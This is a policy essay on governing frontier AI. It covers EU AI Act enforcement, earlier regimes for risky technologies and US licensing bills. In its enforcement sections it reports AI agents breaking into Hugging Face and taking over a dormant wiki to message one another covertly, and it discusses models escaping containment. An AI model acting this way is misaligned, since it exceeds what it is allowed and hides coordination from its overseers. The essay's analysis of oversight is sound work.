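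The AI Act therefore lets companies choose how to meet their binding duties. This keeps much of the flexibility that defenders of voluntary frameworks value, because experts can revise a code faster than legislators can amend a law, and a company with a better method can use it. The White House accord is not backed by comparable duties, so a company that refuses to sign it has no obligation to offer an alternative.

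### What the AI Office can do

The duties came into force a year before anyone could enforce them.

| Date | What began |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Powers to demand information, evaluate models, order measures and impose fines |
| 10 August 2026 | Detailed procedures for evaluations and fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Enforcement for models already on the market before August 2025 |

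Christoph describes the AI Office's powers as steps. The Office can first demand documents. If these are insufficient, or the scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk and, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

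A developer under investigation can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can then make them legally binding and close the matter, as it does in competition cases. This is a useful way to turn a promise into a duty, because the company proposes terms it knows it can meet and cannot drop them later.

Before the Commission's powers began in August, its access to AI models depended on developers' goodwill. Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because it came at short notice, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Commission could only reply that it would ensure access, if needed, once it had those powers.

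The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to companies that refuse corrective measures or supply incomplete information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. For Alphabet, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion, thousands of times California's maximum for a single violation.

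Whether that is enough depends on the company's turnover. The firm in the earlier example gained $900 million by breaking its promise to wait. A 3% fine exceeds that gain only if the firm's turnover is above $30 billion ($900 million ÷ 0.03), or $60 billion if it expects to be caught half the time. A fine would therefore deter Alphabet but might not deter a fast-growing developer with $10 billion in sales, which could be fined at most $300 million. The threat of losing European customers would probably deter such a developer more.

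### Enforcement since August

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the AI Office prefers to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with developers first and keep its formal powers in reserve.

It soon used them, though, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The requests did not go to every developer, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the recipients.

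In September, after further reports about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly raised the possibility of a recall. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously done so in connection with specific incidents. In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office considered them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

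As of 19 October, the Commission had announced no fine and no finding that either company broke the Act. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) stresses that the requests are not accusations. The lack of fines after eleven weeks is weak evidence that the Commission is timid. The EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to large online platforms in 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases under that act produced a fine in the first year.

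Incident reporting has gone less smoothly. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. Outside researchers then discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. The Next Web, citing Reuters, says OpenAI reported this incident, although the Commission would not reveal when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says it did not. Euractiv also says OpenAI did not formally report a third case, in which security researchers found that its agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw.

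The Act does not make clear how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it. Under the code, a company has five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious damage to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment. Agents that secretly coordinate on an abandoned website may cause neither, but a regulator concerned with loss of control would want exactly this kind of early warning. The reporting duty also has no effect when a company fails to notice an incident.

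The Act also does not require an independent investigation after a report, as the research organisation GovAI points out in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The AI Office could use its evaluation powers to look further, but it has few people to do so. It has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Mätzler reports that the office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help reveal incidents that a company overlooks or keeps quiet.

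### Burden and pressure

According to The Decision Magazine, companies including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz warn that the Act's demands could erode Europe's competitiveness in advanced AI. These companies mostly put AI into other products, so their complaint probably concerns the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices. Few companies develop models with systemic risk, and most of the leading developers are American.

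The burden on those few looks modest. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching 10^25 operations would take about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million. A company that can pay that much for a single training run can afford to write a safety framework. The cost is a greater burden for Mistral than for Google, and cheaper chips will bring smaller firms over the threshold unless the Commission raises it. Still, some small European firms want more enforcement. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe's response to the Hugging Face break-in "has been silence", Soares reports.

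A more worrying criticism is that politicians can loosen the rules when industry or a foreign government pushes hard enough. Critics have a good example in the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Most of these duties had been due to start in August 2026.

The Omnibus did not postpone enforcement against general-purpose models, which began on schedule six days later. In May, Christoph found that the draft under negotiation kept the AI Office's powers over model developers intact and gave the office more duties, including sole supervision of AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model. While the package relaxed some rules, Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that it also added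 a ban, from 2 December, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material.

American pressure did not stop enforcement from starting either. In July, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". The Commission sent its first information requests within about a month. Loosening the Act also took eight months of public negotiation, whereas a company can rewrite its own safety framework whenever it likes. But the Commission can go easy on developers without amending the law, by accepting weak answers. Since much of the correspondence is confidential, outsiders might not find out.

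### Models that never go on sale

The Act may also apply too late. It regulates models that companies put on the European market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the German think tank cep, describes a possible "regulatory gap by design", because the model it focuses on was unreleased and the test was internal. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing.

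The Commission says it will not police testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the European market. An official compared such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a little awkward because governments regulate such laboratories before anything escapes.

The text of Article 55, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*, gives some support to the Commission's reading. It requires developers to address risks that may stem from "the development" of their models as well as their sale and use. But that duty applies only to companies with a model on the European market. The Digital SME Alliance points out that one of the models in the Hugging Face case, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may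 not be. An incident involving only unreleased models would be a much harder case for the Commission.

Defenders of the Act can reply that its practical effects extend beyond what its text covers. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and few developers will want to give up so many customers. The AI Office asks, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A developer that improves its barriers to satisfy the office will probably use them for its other models too, because maintaining two security standards is expensive and awkward.

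This works only while the developer wants to sell in Europe. The model that poses the greatest existential risk may be one that a company keeps to itself and uses to speed up its own research. California's law at least requires companies to address this situation in their frameworks. The AI Office's strongest sanction, a recall, would remove a model from the European market, but the developer could keep running it in the United States and use it to build the next one.

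## How earlier dangerous technologies were governed

Scientists and companies largely policed gene splicing, chemical plants and nuclear reactors themselves, while governments signed treaties on ozone-destroying gases, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. Some of the voluntary schemes worked well and one of the treaties failed badly, so the record doesn't simply favour binding rules over promises.

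### Asilomar and the money behind it

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or genes from animal viruses. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and everyone observed it.

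The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out their main principle, that containment should match the estimated risk. The safest experiments needed little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating, while the riskiest needed air locks and showers. The scientists also wanted to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. They deferred a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs.

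The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most recombinant DNA research in the United States, turned the Asilomar conference's recommendations into detailed guidelines in 1976. Congress never passed a law, but the NIH could withhold money. Under the current guidelines, an institution that breaks the rules can lose NIH funding for all its recombinant DNA research, even if a private sponsor paid for the offending project. Scientists' restraint was therefore purely voluntary for only about two years, until the NIH issued its guidelines.

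Compliance became less reliable once there was money to be made. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how researchers racing to clone the insulin gene at the University of California, San Francisco, used DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. After discovering the breach, they kept working with the results for a while before destroying them. An observer in one laboratory there wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech legally avoided the guidelines by building its insulin gene from synthetic DNA. This arguably still served the guidelines' purpose, which was mainly to stop unknown fragments of animal and virus genes from getting into bacteria.

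The NIH guidelines did not cover companies that took no NIH money. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, credit these companies with complying voluntarily, but local governments in the Boston area also required them to comply. Cambridge passed a binding ordinance in 1977. The biotechnology company Biogen could have gone elsewhere, but Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, found that it came to prefer Cambridge, partly because the city had already settled its rules and neighbouring towns had not. Biogen accepted annual inspections but successfully opposed an annual review of its permit. By 2024, ninety communities in the area had their own rules, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. The Boston area's experience shows that companies may value predictable rules more than lax ones, but not that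 regulation attracts industry, since Harvard and MIT were a large part of the attraction and some Californian firms sought out lenient towns.

*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter et al., 2016) cites the early NIH guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. Twenty years after the Asilomar conference, two of its organisers, Berg and Singer, reported in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that millions of experiments had caused no documented harm to public health. By then the NIH had relaxed most of its rules. But because the danger turned out to be small, nobody knows whether the precautions would have contained a serious one. The scientists also had a selfish reason for restraint. Berg later wrote, in a passage quoted in *Trust in Science*, that they feared a public debate "would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

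### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme closely resembles the AI companies' safety frameworks, and economists have studied it for decades. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed the chemical industry favourably, down from 30% a decade earlier. The industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to adopt its codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. Companies set their own targets and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it expelled nobody for falling short in the programme's first decade.

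King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested the programme with emissions data from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. Because some chemicals are far more poisonous than others, they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, counting a pound of the most dangerous as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. Large plants also emit more than small ones, so they estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit and measured how far each plant was above or below that figure.

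Members polluted more than similar companies when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, though that test relied on the few firms that joined or left the programme. They concluded that the programme had probably not helped, and were more cautious about whether it had done harm. Meanwhile, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so it could have cited real progress even though the programme had made no measurable contribution to it.

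Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the others after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. The programme thus seems to have been better at protecting its members' reputations than at reducing air pollution.

A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), also used data on 3,278 plants and found that members of the self-regulation program did not cut pollution relative to comparable plants. However, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants and concluded that membership made accidents less likely. One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If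 so, AI companies' voluntary codes should work better against failures that hurt the developer, such as the theft of its model weights, than against harm to outsiders.

The industry responded to its critics by promising more outside checks. In 2002 its spokesman said it had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and a security programme that outsiders would verify, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 members had to obtain third-party certification. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that certification did not change how fast members' emissions fell. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

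The certifiers made no difference, which is a bad sign for the White House accord because it also relies on outside auditors. The accord shares a weakness with the chemical codes, which set out procedures for companies to follow but no limits on pollution. A company could therefore pass an inspection and still pollute heavily.

### Reactor operators who were hostages of each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, inspect and grade each plant. The grades are confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with those of other companies, and a poor result is embarrassing.

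Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), judged this a surprising success for self-regulation. As the book's title suggests, the operators' main incentive was that another meltdown anywhere could have ended the whole industry. Federal law added a financial incentive, since every operator has to contribute to the compensation after a large enough accident at any one plant. Devanney, a blogger who supports nuclear power, adds that a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

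The institute could also turn to a government regulator. According to King and Lenox, by 2000 it had twice reported its findings about a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. They also note that the nuclear industry had few companies and that regulation limited competition among them. A utility that helped another run its reactor safely did not usually lose customers, whereas an AI company that shares a safety method may be helping a direct competitor.

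According to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' own figures, a typical American nuclear plant went from about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to almost none by 2010. It's hard to say how much credit the institute deserves, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident. But the commission was a slow regulator. The watchdog group POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that had still not been made across at least 62 plants. The institute's expert peer reviewers could notice problems that the commission missed, and the commission could punish operators who ignored the reviewers.

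The arrangement reduces openness because the public doesn't see the grades. The two bodies also work closely together, and they jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), in which the United States accounts for its nuclear safety to other countries. This closeness helps them share expertise but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the regulator is still independent.

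### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful of the treaties. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone shielding the Earth from ultraviolet light, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators and spray cans. The original text required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As the science became clearer, governments tightened this to an almost complete phase-out by 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010, and rich countries paid into a fund that covered much of the cost of switching.

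Members of the Montreal Protocol also agreed to stop trading ozone-depleting chemicals, and some products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. Suppose a country exports $100 million of refrigerators a year, and making them without CFCs would cost it an extra $60 million. If members buy 40% of those exports, the country loses $40 million by staying out, which is less than the cost of switching. Once members buy more than 60%, joining is cheaper. If the treaty's fund pays half the cost of switching, joining is cheaper once members buy more than 30%. Each new member therefore made staying out less attractive for the remaining countries, and the fund helped start this process.

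Every member state of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol. Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

The Montreal Protocol relies mainly on governments' own reports, but scientists can measure the gases in the air. In 2018 they announced that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again. Nobody can monitor AI this way, because satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its chips are computing.

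CFC producers had an easier choice than AI developers have. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support controls on the chemicals partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. A company that gives up building a more capable AI model has no substitute that customers would value as much.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has 188 members but no system for verifying that they comply. Imperiale and Casadevall call it a remarkable diplomatic achievement and point out that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the 50 years since it took effect.

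The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then violated it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the size of the programme only after scientists began to defect in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

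The Biological Weapons Convention was legally binding, but no inspector had the right to visit Sverdlovsk, and a formal complaint would have gone to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing commercial and military secrets. Inspection is difficult because the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons. AI poses a similar problem, because the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, and developers guard their methods closely.

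The Biological Weapons Convention was probably still worth having. A state that must hide its weapons can't easily use them to threaten anyone, and other members could end their own programmes without looking weak. The absence of attacks is only modest evidence for this, though, because armies had rarely used germ weapons before 1975 either.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, five states keep their nuclear weapons and promise to pursue disarmament. The other members give up the right to acquire such weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology.

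Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure uranium and plutonium and compare the results with each plant's records. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. This accounting is difficult even though the material can be measured. If a large plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals to detect whether anyone has moved the material.

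Iraq exposed a worse weakness, because inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared and found nothing seriously wrong while the government ran a large undeclared weapons programme. They discovered the programme's extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information, access to more places and the right to take environmental samples. More than 140 states have accepted it, but states are free to refuse it. An AI auditor who sees only the models and computers that a company declares could miss a secret project in the same way.

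In 1992, samples taken by inspectors in North Korea indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea refused a wider inspection, announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, suspended that decision, and then left in 2003. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The treaty allows any member to leave with three months' notice, and North Korea has kept its weapons despite sanctions.

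Nine states now have nuclear weapons, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That is far fewer than President Kennedy warned of in 1963, when he said there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The treaty deserves some of the credit, but so do American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan, which gave those allies less reason to build their own bombs.

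### What the successes had in common

| Regime | Form | Outside checks | Cost of cheating or staying out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar and the NIH guidelines | Voluntary, then a condition of funding | Biosafety committees and the NIH | Loss of research money | Mostly followed; the danger proved small |
| Responsible Care | Voluntary | None required until 2005 | Very little | No measurable fall in pollution; fewer accidents in one study |
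| Nuclear operators' institute | Industry-run | Staff from other plants | Embarrassment, insurance problems, possible shutdown | Far fewer emergency shutdowns |
| Montreal Protocol | Treaty | Measurements of the air | Loss of trade and funding | About 99% phased out |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Treaty | None | Very little | Huge Soviet violation; no known attack by a state |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Treaty | International inspectors | Sanctions and loss of technology | Nine nuclear-armed states |

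Legal form alone predicts little about these results. Responsible Care was voluntary and the Biological Weapons Convention was binding, but members of both could take credit for joining without proving that they complied. The nuclear institute and the Montreal Protocol also differ in form, but members of both had something valuable to lose.

Checking compliance matters, but violations must also have consequences. Certification added little to Responsible Care, and inspectors caught North Korea's violations but didn't stop them. King draws a similar lesson about industry programmes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business. Effective programmes evaluate members clearly and impartially, and rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

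Law still has an important indirect role, because states control most of the strong penalties. Only a government can shut down a reactor or ban imports. King and Lenox observe that competition law often restricts how far a trade association can punish its own members, and the same law may stop AI companies from enforcing a pact to slow down. The record therefore supports binding institutions that can inspect and punish much more than it supports a treaty or statute that merely declares a duty.

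Six cases cannot establish a general law, and these were not chosen at random. People tend to cite the precedents that suit them. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) appeals to the governance of nuclear weapons and infectious diseases, while an opponent of treaties could start with the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. The list also leaves out proposals that were never adopted, such as the 1946 United States plan to put atomic energy under international control, which failed within a few years. There is also a survivorship bias, since nobody would be alive to study a regime whose failure had caused human extinction.

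### How well the comparisons fit AI

Inspectors could monitor AI by counting the chips used to train it. Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, notes that training a powerful model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and that one Taiwanese company dominates their manufacture. That makes AI easier to monitor than germ weapons, which is why some treaty proposals borrow from nuclear inspections. But Llerena also cites nuclear experts who warn that AI differs from nuclear weapons. Physics limits how little plutonium a bomb can use, while the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling. A finished model is also a file that a thief can copy.

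There are few frontier developers, closer in number to nuclear operators than to the roughly 1,500 chemical companies that King and Lenox studied. A small group can watch its members more easily, but this one may not stay small, because cheaper training lets more companies in.

AI compares worst on commercial value. Gene splicing had no products when the scientists paused, and compliance with the guidelines slipped within two years, once there was insulin to sell. AI companies already have enormous revenues and investors who expect more. A rule that requires them to give up a profitable model needs a much larger penalty or reward than the one that persuaded biologists to wait seven months.

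The older regimes also had more time. Rich countries took just over eight years to phase out CFCs after signing the Montreal Protocol. The International Atomic Energy Agency adopted stronger inspections six years after discovering Iraq's nuclear programme, and the chemical industry took 16 years to require outside certification. An AI regime that corrected its mistakes at that pace could be several generations of models out of date. The Montreal Protocol offers a partial solution: its members can tighten the schedule for chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty.

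Most of the regimes followed a disaster or a visible danger. Bhopal came before Responsible Care, Three Mile Island before the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and Hiroshima before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica, but they knew the hole existed. Only the biologists at Asilomar restrained themselves over a danger that was still hypothetical, and they accepted only modest limits. The AI break-ins of 2026 are also a visible danger, and may be enough to justify rules about testing and containment. They do much less to justify the burdensome restrictions that an existential danger might require, and governments have little experience of imposing such restrictions before a disaster.

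## Proposals for licensing and resident examiners

In the United States, airlines cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design, but an AI developer can release a new model without anyone's approval. Several proposals would bring AI regulation closer to aviation's, and two developers have already let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

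### How approval would work

Under a licensing rule, the developer would apply for approval, because it has the model and most of the evidence. It would submit the results of required tests or a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for a particular use. A regulator, or private evaluators working under its authority, would check the evidence and look for what the developer had missed. The regulator could approve the model, refuse it, or allow a limited release, for example to vetted customers only. A developer that disagreed could appeal within the agency and then to a court, and the model would stay off the market in the meantime.

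The most important part of the design is whether a model stays off the market until someone approves it or stays on the market until someone proves it dangerous. Under the first rule, delay costs the developer money, so the developer has good reason to produce convincing evidence quickly, whereas under the second it gains by answering slowly.

Approval also has to be reversible, because developers keep modifying their models and customers find new uses for them. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people, and kept it grounded for 20 months. A regulator could similarly order a company to switch off a model that runs on its own servers, although this would hurt businesses that depend on the model. But neither the regulator nor the company could recall a model once people had downloaded its weights.

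Approval before training is harder, since there is no model to test yet. The regulator would have to judge the developer's plan for how much computing power it will use, how it will protect the weights, and which results would make it stop training. This would cover models that never go on sale, and it might catch the kind of trouble that began during training at OpenAI. But nobody can predict a model's abilities precisely before training it. A more practical rule might require the developer to pause at agreed points, test the partly trained model and get permission to continue.

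A 2024 U.S. Senate bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The current bill closest to licensing comes from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. According to Biometric Update, it would forbid developers to release a covered model, even as open source, unless they complied with an Energy Department testing programme. They would have to take part in the tests but would not have to pass them. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

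### What Amodei asked for

The aviation comparison comes from *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay in which Amodei argues that frontier models should go through technical testing and auditing as aircraft do. He wants the government to block or reverse the release of any model that falls short of high safety standards. Outside evaluators would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. They could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei also wants safeguards against political favouritism, strong protection for model weights and prompt reporting of incidents.

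He had previously favoured laws that mainly required transparency, because he thought nobody knew enough about the risks to write good rules. Citing Anthropic's own safety policy, he writes that requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of a company's compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. He thinks AI may soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and need stricter rules, but he would not write those rules yet.

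This is a good argument for letting a regulator revise its standards as it learns, so it counts against the bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the draft does not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

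### Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act

The main rival to Anthropic's draft is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Neither bill would require approval before a model's release. FRONTIER would license evaluators but not models, and Anthropic's draft would license neither.

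| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need a licence, which Commerce can revoke | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who can halt a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| Trigger | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A foreseeable and imminent risk of the same size |
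| When a court gets involved | After a final order | Before any order |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day for most breaches and $10 million a day for defying an order; prison for wilful defiance | In the framework behind the draft, fines tied to worldwide revenue |
| State laws | Overrides duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Overrides similar duties and stops states from suspending a model |

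Quartz (2026) reported the revenue-based fines, which would rise with repeated violations, when Anthropic published its framework in June.

Under FRONTIER, a company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would examine internal use as well as public releases. It would report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary.

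The Secretary could then issue a provisional order that would take effect as soon as the company received it, without advance warning if the danger were urgent enough. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide, and would have to show that the evidence supported the order. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, though the Secretary could renew it on new findings. Courts could review only final orders, except in constitutional challenges, and a final order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. Orders would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not escape an order by fine-tuning and renaming the model.

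Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before blocking a model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm of blocking the model. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

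Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and must be protected from abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that nobody ever uses it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and argues that a dangerous model has to be shut down first and any dispute settled afterward. He is right about dangers that could spread within hours, but a court could act that fast too. The workplace safety law that Cimino cited as a template lets a judge issue a temporary order without notifying the employer, so a similar clause would answer much of the criticism.

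The draft is still far from aviation regulation, under which the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft without showing that a crash is imminent. It also drops the essay's condition that the government authorise and inspect private evaluators. Cimino says Anthropic will revise the language on state laws and make clear that states can regulate evaluators. Hashim is generally scathing about the draft but thinks its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research improve on FRONTIER.

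One weakness of FRONTIER that its supporters mention less often is that it treats a model's risk as acceptable if the expected benefits outweigh it, even if the developer could cheaply make the model safer. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 0.04% chance of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $40 billion, so the model passes. It passes even if a $1 billion precaution would halve the risk and so reduce the expected loss by $20 billion. Commerce could add a requirement to take such precautions in its rules.

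The bill also uses the threshold of 10^26 operations, which Commerce may raise but not lower. Many of the 2026 Claude models that Kaplan described would probably not be subject to the verifier or the emergency orders. The bill would fine a company for denying the verifier access, but not for ignoring the verifier's advice unless Commerce made that advice mandatory by rule.

The penalties for defying an order are much more serious. A fine of $10 million a day would, in 90 days, wipe out the $900 million that the firm gained by breaking its promise to wait. Its executives would probably worry more about the possibility of ten years in prison.

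### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Trump's June order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing under the testing scheme. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* entry listed the bill as pending in committee in September. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

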